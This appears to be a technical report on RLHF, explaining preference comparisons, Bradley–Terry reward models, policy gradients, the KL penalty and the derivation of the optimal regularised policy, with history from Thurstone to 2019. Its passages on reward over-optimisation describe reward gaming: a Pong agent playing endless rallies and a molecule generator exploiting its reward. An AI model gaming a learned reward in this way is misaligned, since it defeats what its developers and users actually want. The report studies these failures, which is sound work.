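# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Preference Data, Reward Models and the KL-Regularised Objective

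## What RLHF is and the concepts it uses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a machine-learning model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks by giving each output a numerical score. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that score well. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games before applying it to language models, and in 2022 OpenAI said it had used RLHF to train ChatGPT. RLHF is now one part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a language model after it has learned from the bulk of its text.

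### Tasks that people can judge but not specify

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error on a reward, a number that rates its behaviour. In a video game, the reward can be the score. For many tasks, though, nobody knows how to write a rule that computes the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how. A designer can write a rough approximation, but the robot may then satisfy it and still scramble the egg badly.

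Another option is to show the system what to do and let it imitate, but that works only where someone can do the task. In one of the paper's test cases, the researchers wanted Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. No person can demonstrate a backflip in Hopper's body, but anyone can watch two clips of a second or two each and say which looks more like a backflip. After the researchers made 900 such comparisons in under an hour, Hopper could repeatedly do a backflip and land upright.

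RLHF is for tasks where no mechanical check can measure the quality of an output. Most people could not write the ideal reply to a frightened patient, for example, and no formula measures how good a reply is, but people shown two drafts usually prefer one. Where a mechanical check does exist, such as a unit test for code or a known answer to a sum, developers can use it as the reward instead of human judgement.

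Raters in RLHF usually compare outputs instead of scoring them out of ten, mostly because scores are inconsistent. Two raters may give the same output a seven and a five, and the same rater may be harsher on some occasions than on others. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores.

### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, and so on until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product, one factor per token:

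$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 as the first token, then gives the end marker a probability of 0.5. The one-word response "Paris" has probability $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. All other possible responses, including "Paris, of course", have a total probability of 0.6.

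A language model defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt, which makes it a policy in the language of reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. For a thermostat, the situation is the room temperature and the actions are turning the heater on or off. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response. One can also treat each token as an action and the text so far as the situation. Both descriptions are correct, and the product above connects them, but work on RLHF often treats the whole response as a single action because the reward arrives once, when the response is complete.

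*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a book-length introduction to the subject, describes two further differences from textbook reinforcement learning that matter later in this report. In the standard RLHF setup, a response does not affect which prompt comes next, so the policy does not need to plan for a long chain of consequences. A game-playing agent also typically starts from random behaviour, whereas the policy in RLHF starts as a capable language model, so training can damage abilities it already has.

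### The usual stages

Before RLHF, pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token of text, mostly from the web. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, point out that this is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model straight out of pretraining, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009, as many web pages might. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

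Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of those responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but on much more carefully chosen text. SFT teaches the model to answer questions, but it has limits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, notes that good demonstrations are expensive and slow to produce, and that for tone, politeness or creativity there is no single correct response to copy. One could add that the demonstrations never show the model what to avoid.

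Developers usually keep a frozen copy of the SFT model as a record of the policy's starting point. This copy is called the reference model and written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

In the next stage, comparison, the model generates two or more responses to the same prompt and a rater says which is better. In one pair that Liu and colleagues use, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", while the other named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised the user to check a recent source. The rater preferred the second. The label records only that preference, which might reflect the right name, the caveat or simply the fuller answer, and the reward model has to learn which from thousands of other pairs.

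The reward model is typically a language model whose final layer is replaced by one that outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$. Training fits it to the raters' choices under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their scores.

The last stage is policy optimisation. The policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, in the early systems) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. No person takes part in this loop, which saves a great deal of human labour because reinforcement learning needs far more trials than people could feasibly judge. In the robot and game experiments of Christiano and colleagues, raters saw less than one per cent of what the agent did.

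Developers can repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs and training a new reward model on them. Ouyang and colleagues describe this loop, though most of their comparisons used outputs from supervised models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

### Expected reward and the policy gradient

In a toy case, a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 2, 1 and −1. The expected reward is the average score weighted by probability: 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.1. If training changes the probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the expected reward rises to 1.5. Policy optimisation aims to increase the expected reward in this way, averaged over all the prompts in the training set.

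With a real model nobody can list the responses, since there are astronomically many, so the algorithm has to estimate the average from samples. There is a second obstacle. The policy has billions of adjustable parameters, collectively $\theta$, and training needs to know in which direction to nudge them. The usual tool for that is calculus, but between the parameters and the score stands a random draw of tokens, and one cannot differentiate through a random draw in the ordinary way. The policy gradient gets around this:

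$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

$J(\theta)$ is the expected reward, and $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the direction in parameter space along which a quantity rises fastest. To follow the right-hand side, one samples a response from the current policy, finds the parameter change that would make that response more likely, and takes a step in that direction in proportion to the reward, or in the opposite direction if the reward is negative. Over many samples, the steps average out to the direction that raises expected reward. The derivation needs only one fact from calculus, that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This fact replaces a sum over all responses, which is impossible to compute, with an average over sampled ones.

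The method uses only the value of the reward, so the same procedure can run whether that value comes from a unit test, a human rater or a random number generator. It is also imprecise, because the reward is one number for a response that may be hundreds of tokens long. In its simplest form, the update pushes up the probability of every token in a high-scoring response, even the tokens of a wrong date.

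Maximising expected reward alone leads to an extreme policy. In the toy case, the best policy produces A every time, for an expected reward of 2, and never produces B, even though B's score was decent. That might be acceptable if the scores were exactly right, but they never are, so developers want to measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point and penalise that distance.

### KL divergence and its two directions

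The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of responses,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

With the trained policy (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) as $P$ and the reference model (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) as $Q$, the three terms of the KL divergence are 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.2355, 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.0811 and 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.0693. They add up to about 0.085 nats, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. So in the toy case, the policy's expected reward rose by 0.4, and its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.085 nats.

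If the two distributions are swapped, the sum is about 0.092. KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Because it is not symmetric, it is not a distance in the mathematical sense, though people in the field call it "KL distance".

The asymmetry is small when the numbers are this close, but it can be large when some response is very rare under one of the distributions. Suppose the reference probabilities are (0.6, 0.399, 0.001), where the third response is gibberish, and training moves the policy to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Then $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is 0.37 nats, while $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ is only 0.10. If the two distributions are swapped, so that the policy almost never gives a response that the reference model gives one time in ten, the first divergence is 0.10 nats and the second is 0.37.

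The two directions of the KL divergence differ because each takes its average under the distribution written first. $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, usually called the reverse KL, penalises the policy for producing outputs that the reference model rarely produces. $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the forward KL, penalises the policy for no longer producing outputs that the reference model often produces. According to Lambert, the forward direction is closer to what people use to make one model imitate another.

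RLHF normally uses the reverse direction, as a penalty subtracted from the reward. This is practical because reverse KL is the average of $\ln \pi(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses drawn from the policy, which the training loop is already generating. Reverse KL also penalises text that is very unlikely under the reference model, and text that earns a high score by accident is often of this kind. But the penalty for lost variety is fairly small. In the first example, a policy that always gives response A has a reverse KL of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while its forward KL is infinite.

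### Why the learned reward is a proxy

Developers want a model that serves its users well, but they optimise the output of a reward model, a network that predicts the choices of some raters. The reward model stands in for the raters, and the raters, who work through a queue of comparisons under written guidelines, stand in for the people who will eventually use the system. Either substitution can go wrong without the other.

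Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons it learned from and still produce a large loss once a policy is optimised against it. Suppose the correct scores for 1,000 responses all lie between −3 and 3, and a reward model gets 999 of them exactly right but gives the remaining response 10 instead of −1. The average error is only 0.011, but policy optimisation raises the probability of whatever scores highest, which here is the mistake. Optimisation also leads the policy to generate text that was rare or absent in the comparison data, where there is no evidence that the scores are right.

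A small experiment by Christiano and colleagues shows this happening without human error. They trained an agent to play Pong, the table-tennis video game, using comparisons from a program that read the game's real score, but they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. The reward model captured only part of what winning involves. In some runs the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The researchers concluded that new comparisons need to be collected while the policy trains.

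This failure is called reward over-optimisation. Past some point in training, the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls. Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new ones by the same measure. In over-optimisation, the policy may also score well on new prompts, but the reward model's score no longer reflects the goal. He considers the problem unavoidable with any learned reward. His argument rests on the nature of the reward signal and does not establish how soon quality starts to fall or how steeply.

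Even a reward model that predicted every rater's choice would reproduce the raters' biases. People judging text may favour an answer that sounds supportive or confident over one that is accurate and appropriately uncertain. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would only measure these biases more precisely.

Raters also disagree, and some of the disagreement is not error. Suppose 60 per cent of them prefer a short answer to a question and 40 per cent prefer a long one. The usual reward model is fitted as if everyone shared one scale of quality, so it gives the short answer a somewhat higher score. A policy that maximises this score with no other constraint gives everyone the short answer, including people who prefer the long one. Liu and colleagues say that developers have to decide before any fitting whether the target should be an average preference, a separate one for each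 group or person, or a compromise that holds up across all of them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the preferences that shaped InstructGPT came mostly from the labellers they had hired and from the researchers themselves, and did not claim that these represented human values in general.

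## Before 2018: learning a reward from pairwise comparisons

The statistical method behind the reward model dates from the 1920s. Psychologists wanted to measure qualities that no instrument could measure, such as how good a sample of handwriting is. They asked people to compare samples two at a time and used the choices to place each sample on a numerical scale.

### From inconsistent choices to a scale

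In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, the psychologist Louis Thurstone (1927) started from the fact that someone who compares the same two handwriting samples several times does not always pick the same one. Thurstone supposed that the impression a sample makes fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. The fluctuations rarely reverse the choice if the samples are far apart in quality, but the choices split almost evenly if they are close, so the split indicates how far apart they are. In the simplest version of Thurstone's law, all impressions fluctuate independently and by the same amount, following a normal distribution. A sample that is picked over another 76 per cent of the time is then better by one standard deviation of the impressions that a single sample makes.

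RLHF normally uses a close relative of Thurstone's law, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Bradley worked on taste and smell tests, in which people tire quickly and can judge only a few samples at a time. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, acknowledges that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same model in the 1920s for chess players. Each item $i$ has a positive number $w_i$, its worth, and the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is

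$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}$$

An item with a worth of 3 beats an item with a worth of 1 three times in four. Bradley fits the model to a taste test of four versions of one product and gets worths of 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. Nobody had compared the third version with the fourth, but the model still predicts that the third would win 0.229/(0.229 + 0.143), or about 62 per cent, of the time.

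Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect about two dozen ways of arriving at this formula. One of them, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1955, starts from betting odds. Suppose the odds that a judge prefers A to B are 3 to 1, and the odds for B over C are 2 to 1. Good required odds to multiply along such a chain, so the odds for A over C must be 6 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If C serves as a fixed reference and each item's score $r$ is the logarithm of its odds against C, then A scores ln 6, B scores ln 2, and the log-odds of A over B are the difference, ln 3. For any two items,

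$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)} = r_A - r_B$$

Solving for the probability gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This is the same model as before, with each score equal to the logarithm of a worth. Thurstone's version replaces the logistic function with the normal cumulative distribution function. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the two usually give very similar results in practice.

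### The loss and its gradient

A statistician comparing four versions of a product can estimate a separate worth for each. A reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it computes the score $r_\phi(x, y)$ using a network with adjustable parameters $\phi$. Liu and colleagues point out that if the network's internal representation of the text stays fixed and only the final layer is trained, the fitting is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. In practice, developers usually train the whole network.

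Maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method, picks the parameters under which the raters' actual choices are most probable. Let $y_w$ be the response that a rater preferred and $y_l$ the one that the rater rejected. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that choice is $\sigma(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l))$. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign gives a quantity to minimise. The loss for one comparison is

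$$\ell(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

Training minimises its average over all the comparisons. Later work on language assistants also used rankings of more than two responses.

Suppose the reward model gives two responses scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring response with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. If the rater does, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. The opposite choice has a predicted probability of 0.269 and a loss of 1.313. The two losses always differ by the gap between the scores, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, on every comparison.

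To see how training changes the scores, write $d$ for the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. The slope of $\sigma(d)$ is $\sigma(d)(1 - \sigma(d))$, so the slope of $-\log \sigma(d)$ is $-(1 - \sigma(d))$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is therefore

$$\nabla_\phi \ell = -\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x, y_w) - \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x, y_l)\big]$$

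A training step moves against this gradient, which raises the score of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The step is scaled by $1 - \sigma(d)$, the probability the model gave to the response the rater rejected, so most of the learning comes from choices the model rated as unlikely. In the example, the factor is 0.269 if the rater prefers the response the model scored higher and 0.731 if not. If the preferred response already scores 5 higher than the rejected one, the factor is below 0.01.

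If 70 per cent of raters prefer A to B, the pushes in the two directions balance when $\sigma(d) = 0.7$, which is a gap of about 0.85. If every rater prefers A, they never balance, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so developers need another way to limit the scores, such as a penalty on large parameters. The gap measures how reliably people prefer one response, which can differ from how much better it is. If nearly everyone prefers a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one, the model will put a wide gap between them even though the mistake hardly matters.

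### What comparisons leave undetermined

The loss depends only on differences between scores. If the two responses in the example scored 101.2 and 100.2, the predicted probability would still be 0.731 and the loss would be the same. Adding a constant to the scores of all the responses to a prompt, even a different constant for each prompt, doesn't change how well the model fits the data. The comparisons therefore contain no information about whether a good answer to one question is better than a good answer to another. Thurstone could likewise choose any sample as the zero point of his scale.

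In principle the constant does not change which policy is best, because every response to the prompt gains the same amount, but it does affect training. With scores of 101.2 and 100.2, the policy gradient strongly raises the probability of either response when it is sampled, and the small difference between them becomes clear only over a very large number of samples. This is the practical reason for normalising rewards. Christiano and colleagues shifted theirs to a mean of zero and rescaled them to a fixed standard deviation before using them to train the policy.

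Unlike shifting the scores, rescaling them changes the predicted probability. Doubling both scores in the example raises it from 0.731 to 0.881, so the data determine the scale of the scores as well as their order. Researchers who rescale a fitted reward to a size that suits the reinforcement learning algorithm can no longer interpret differences in the reward as log-odds.

### What the model assumes about raters

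Multiplying odds along a chain is a strong assumption. If the model predicts that most raters prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, it must also predict that most prefer A to C. No set of scores can represent a cycle in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the three majorities are the same size, the best fit gives all three options the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, even if raters were nearly unanimous about each. A group can produce such a cycle even when every member's preferences are consistent, which matters for the later work on disagreement.

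The model also assumes that noise depends only on the gap between the scores. Under this assumption, every rater is equally reliable, and two pairs with the same gap are equally hard to judge. By contrast, the general form of Thurstone's law allowed for some samples being more ambiguous than others, and for a judge in a generous mood overrating both samples at once.

Statisticians can test these assumptions when judges have compared the same few items many times. Bradley's test compares the model's fit with that of a looser model, which gives each pair its own probability without requiring consistency across pairs. For the four versions of the product in the taste test, the looser model fitted only slightly better, and chance could easily explain the difference. Bradley reports that in his experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fits well. When it does not, some items often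 have a characteristic that the others lack, and judges may be responding to it. These results are only weak evidence about text, since two responses to a prompt can differ in accuracy, length, tone and much else at once.

Thurstone thought it safe to pool the choices of many judges as long as the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features. Bradley gives an example of two judges who were split over roast pork from pigs on three different diets. The first judge preferred the meat from diet 1 in only one of ten comparisons, while the second preferred it in seven of ten. A test on the pooled data shows no clear difference between the diets, but a test on the separate data shows that the judges disagreed by more than chance would explain. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices would have learned that diet hardly matters, even though it mattered to both judges.

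### Earlier work on preferences in reinforcement learning

Around 2011, researchers began to use comparisons to train systems that act, because rewards were difficult to write by hand. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) note in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that a designer has to consider how the reward will affect both the progress of learning and the resulting behaviour.

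Systems of this period differed in what they learned from the comparisons (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*). Some learned a policy directly. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind. Their system showed the expert two short runs from the same starting point and used the answers to narrow down the target. It selected its questions to keep their number as low as possible. But the experiments used simulated answers, and Christiano and colleagues doubted that the method would extend to complex tasks or real people. Other systems learned to predict preferences. For example, the system in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) ranks the available actions.

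Another group learned a reward function and then optimised it, which is the approach RLHF inherited. Christiano and colleagues say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *APRIL* (2012). *APRIL* handled small problems, in which a robot might have four ways of moving and the reward was a weighted sum of hand-written features. People compared whole runs in *APRIL*, but Christiano and colleagues asked them to compare short clips, and so collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time. Their main contribution was to make the approach work with deep neural networks, on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and on video games where the reward model took only screen images as input.

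### The 2017 method

Their system ran three processes at the same time. The policy acted in the simulation while a policy-gradient algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward. The software sent a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour, and the reward model trained on the answers. The person could choose either clip, call a tie, or say that the two were impossible to compare. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the software discarded pairs that the person said were impossible to compare.

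The reward model gave a number to each step of behaviour, and a clip's score was the sum of those numbers. The researchers applied the Bradley–Terry loss to the scores of the two clips. On the robot tasks a clip contained between 15 and 60 steps, so a single choice did not show which step had made the difference. The reward model had to learn this from many overlapping cases.

They made one change to the Bradley–Terry model itself. In the standard model, the chance that a rater picks the worse clip shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, but real people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. The researchers assumed that 10 per cent of answers were random, which gives

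$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + 0.05$$

The predicted probability then cannot exceed 0.95. Under the standard loss, one wrong answer on a pair whose scores differ by 10 adds about 10 to the loss. With the change it adds about 3, so a few wrong answers distort the scores less.

They also trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random resampling of the comparisons, then normalised and averaged their outputs. To choose which pairs to show people, the software drew ten times as many candidates as it needed, had all three models predict the answer to each, and selected the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The idea was that a comparison teaches little if the models already agree on the result. Later work used ensembles to resist over-optimisation.

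### Results on robots and games

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and compared three sources of reward. The first was human choices between clips, mostly made by contractors who had read a short description of the task and took three to five seconds per answer. The second was a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. The third was the true reward itself, used in ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers removed clues that might have revealed the goal, such as the score on the Atari screen and the end of an episode when a robot fell over.

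On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning, although training was less stable. Agents trained on 1,400 answers from the program did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward may guide learning better because it gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on the task with a four-legged robot called Ant. There, people did better than the program, apparently because their instructions asked them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

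Results on Atari were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. With the program's answers, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but fell short on Breakout and Space Invaders. Agents trained on human answers usually did about as well as those trained on the program's answers, or slightly worse. On Qbert, the agent trained on human answers failed to finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human answers beat the standard algorithm trained on the true reward. An agent that explores at random seldom overtakes a car, so it seldom earns any reward, but people gave credit for getting closer to overtaking. Each result from human answers comes from a single run, so small differences between human and program answers could be due to chance.

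The backflip, which took 900 comparisons, was one of three behaviours for which no reward function existed. The researchers, who gave the feedback themselves this time, also used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg. They used about 1,300 to teach an Enduro agent to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background confused it. These results could not be checked against a true reward, so the evidence for them is videos in which people can see the behaviour.

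The researchers estimated that computing for one Atari run cost about $25, while 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the American minimum wage. Because the two costs were already similar, they saw little to gain from reducing the number of labels much further.

### What happened when they removed parts of the method

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered, using the program's error-free answers. The clearest result came from the experiment that produced the endless Pong rallies, in which they collected all the comparisons before training. The agents had 5,000 labels, nearly as many as the usual 5,500, and all were correct, so the problem was when the researchers had collected them. Early clips show an untrained policy, which constantly loses points and rarely wins one, so the reward model had few examples of a point won.

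Selecting pairs deliberately helped less than one might expect, and on some tasks it led to worse performance than choosing them at random. The researchers called their selection method a crude approximation and thought a better one would estimate how much each answer was likely to improve the reward model.

Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. When the robot agents learned from single frames instead of clips, they needed many more comparisons to reach the same performance. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and after that their time grew in proportion to its length. The researchers chose roughly the shortest clips for which this initial time no longer made up most of the total.

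They also tested comparisons against scores, using labels free of human error. One reward model was trained to predict the exact total reward of each clip, and another learned only from which of two clips had the higher total. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though they contain less information. The researchers attributed this to the size of the rewards varying a great deal, which makes the exact numbers hard to predict, whereas a comparison only requires the right order. On Atari, where they had reduced the rewards to little more than plus or minus one, neither approach was consistently better. For those games, the case for comparisons depends on people comparing clips more consistently than they score them, which an experiment with error-free scores could not test.

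## 2017 to 2019: the KL penalty and the policy it implies

Christiano and colleagues trained agents that started from random behaviour, so a KL penalty would have had no earlier abilities to preserve. The penalty came to RLHF from work on music generation.

### Melodies, molecules and chatbots

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, which appeared at a conference in 2017, started with a recurrent neural network that had learned from 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. Its melodies wandered, and 63 per cent of the notes belonged to a run that repeated one note too often. The researchers turned some rules of composition into a reward: stay in key, resolve leaps, repeat motifs, don't keep playing the same note. They knew that the rules covered only part of what makes a melody pleasant. To preserve what the network had learned from real songs, they froze one copy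 of it and trained another to maximise

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(\tau)]}{c} - D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Here $\tau$ is a melody, $q$ is the network in training, $p$ is the frozen copy and $c$ is a constant. Multiplying the objective by $c$ gives the expected reward minus $c$ times the KL divergence, so $c$ corresponds to the coefficient $\beta$ in RLHF. The idea comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a system earns reward while staying close to a default behaviour.

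Excessive repetition fell almost to zero, and in an online study with 192 ratings, listeners preferred the melodies of all three tuned versions to those of the original network. The researchers also trained a network on the rules alone. It learned the rules but lost what the original network had learned from songs. Under the original network, its notes had an average log-probability of −3.65, about the same as notes chosen at random from the 38 available actions.

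The same paper gives an early example of the penalty's limits. The researchers applied their method to strings of characters that encode molecules, with a reward for properties useful in a drug. They noticed that a network could exploit this reward by producing the single character N every time, or a long chain of carbon atoms, so they added separate penalties against both. The tuned network still favoured simple molecules with a lot of carbon, and one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. The KL penalty works against an exploit only if the frozen copy would rarely produce it. Carbon is common in the training data, so the frozen copy gives it a high probability and the penalty hardly discourages it.

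By 2019 the reward came from people. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chatbots on signs that users were enjoying a conversation, such as positive sentiment in their replies and the number of words they typed. They thought asking for explicit ratings would not scale. Their system learned from a fixed collection of past conversations and could not try new replies during training, so its estimates of reward were unreliable for replies unlike those in the collection. Penalising divergence from a model of ordinary conversation kept the chatbot closer to replies for which there was evidence.

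Jaques and colleagues also explained what the penalty consists of. Written out, the negative of the reverse KL is

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\ln \pi(y \mid x)]$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The $\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$ term rewards text that is likely under the reference model, and the entropy term rewards variety. On its own, the $\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$ term would favour the single most likely response, while entropy on its own would favour random tokens. The melody experiment gives little evidence that the entropy term matters. One of the tuned versions left it out, and listeners rated its melodies about as highly as those of the best version that included it. (The researchers did put some randomness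 back in when they generated the melodies.)

### The modified reward

At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined the penalty with a reward model trained on explicit human choices and applied both to a large pretrained language model. Their policy maximised the average of a modified reward:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

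Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference model to give a certain response. The response then loses 0.1 × ln 20, or 0.30, from its score. If the policy has become less likely to give it, the logarithm is negative and the response gains a bonus. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the subtracted term is $\beta$ times the reverse KL. (Later systems apply it token by token.)

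$R$ contains the policy's own probabilities and so changes whenever the policy does, but the usual policy gradient assumes a reward that does not depend on the parameters. Differentiating $R$ adds the term $-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi(y \mid x)]$. This term is zero because it equals $-\beta$ times the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, and that sum is always 1. The ordinary policy gradient therefore still works, as Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*.

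Ziegler and colleagues gave the penalty three purposes. It acts as an entropy bonus, as in the chatbot work, and keeps the policy from moving too far from the range in which the reward model is valid. Whether it prevents over-optimisation is a question for later experiments. The third purpose applied to their tasks of continuing a story in a given style. Raters judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the reference model partly defined a good answer.

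### Deriving the optimal policy

The objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, leaving $x$ out of the notation, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y)/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can go inside the other logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

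This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator do not add up to 1. Call their sum $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Dividing by it gives a proper distribution, which with the prompt put back is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The denominator inside the logarithm is now $Z$ times $\pi^*(y)$. The factor $Z$ is the same for every response, so it comes out of the sum:

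$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy does not affect $\beta \ln Z$, so maximising $J$ is the same as minimising the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$. This divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum, and any other policy has a lower $J$ by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives two conditions for this result, that $Z$ is finite and that the policy gives probability only to responses the reference model can also produce. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by setting the derivative of $J$ to zero with a Lagrange multiplier.

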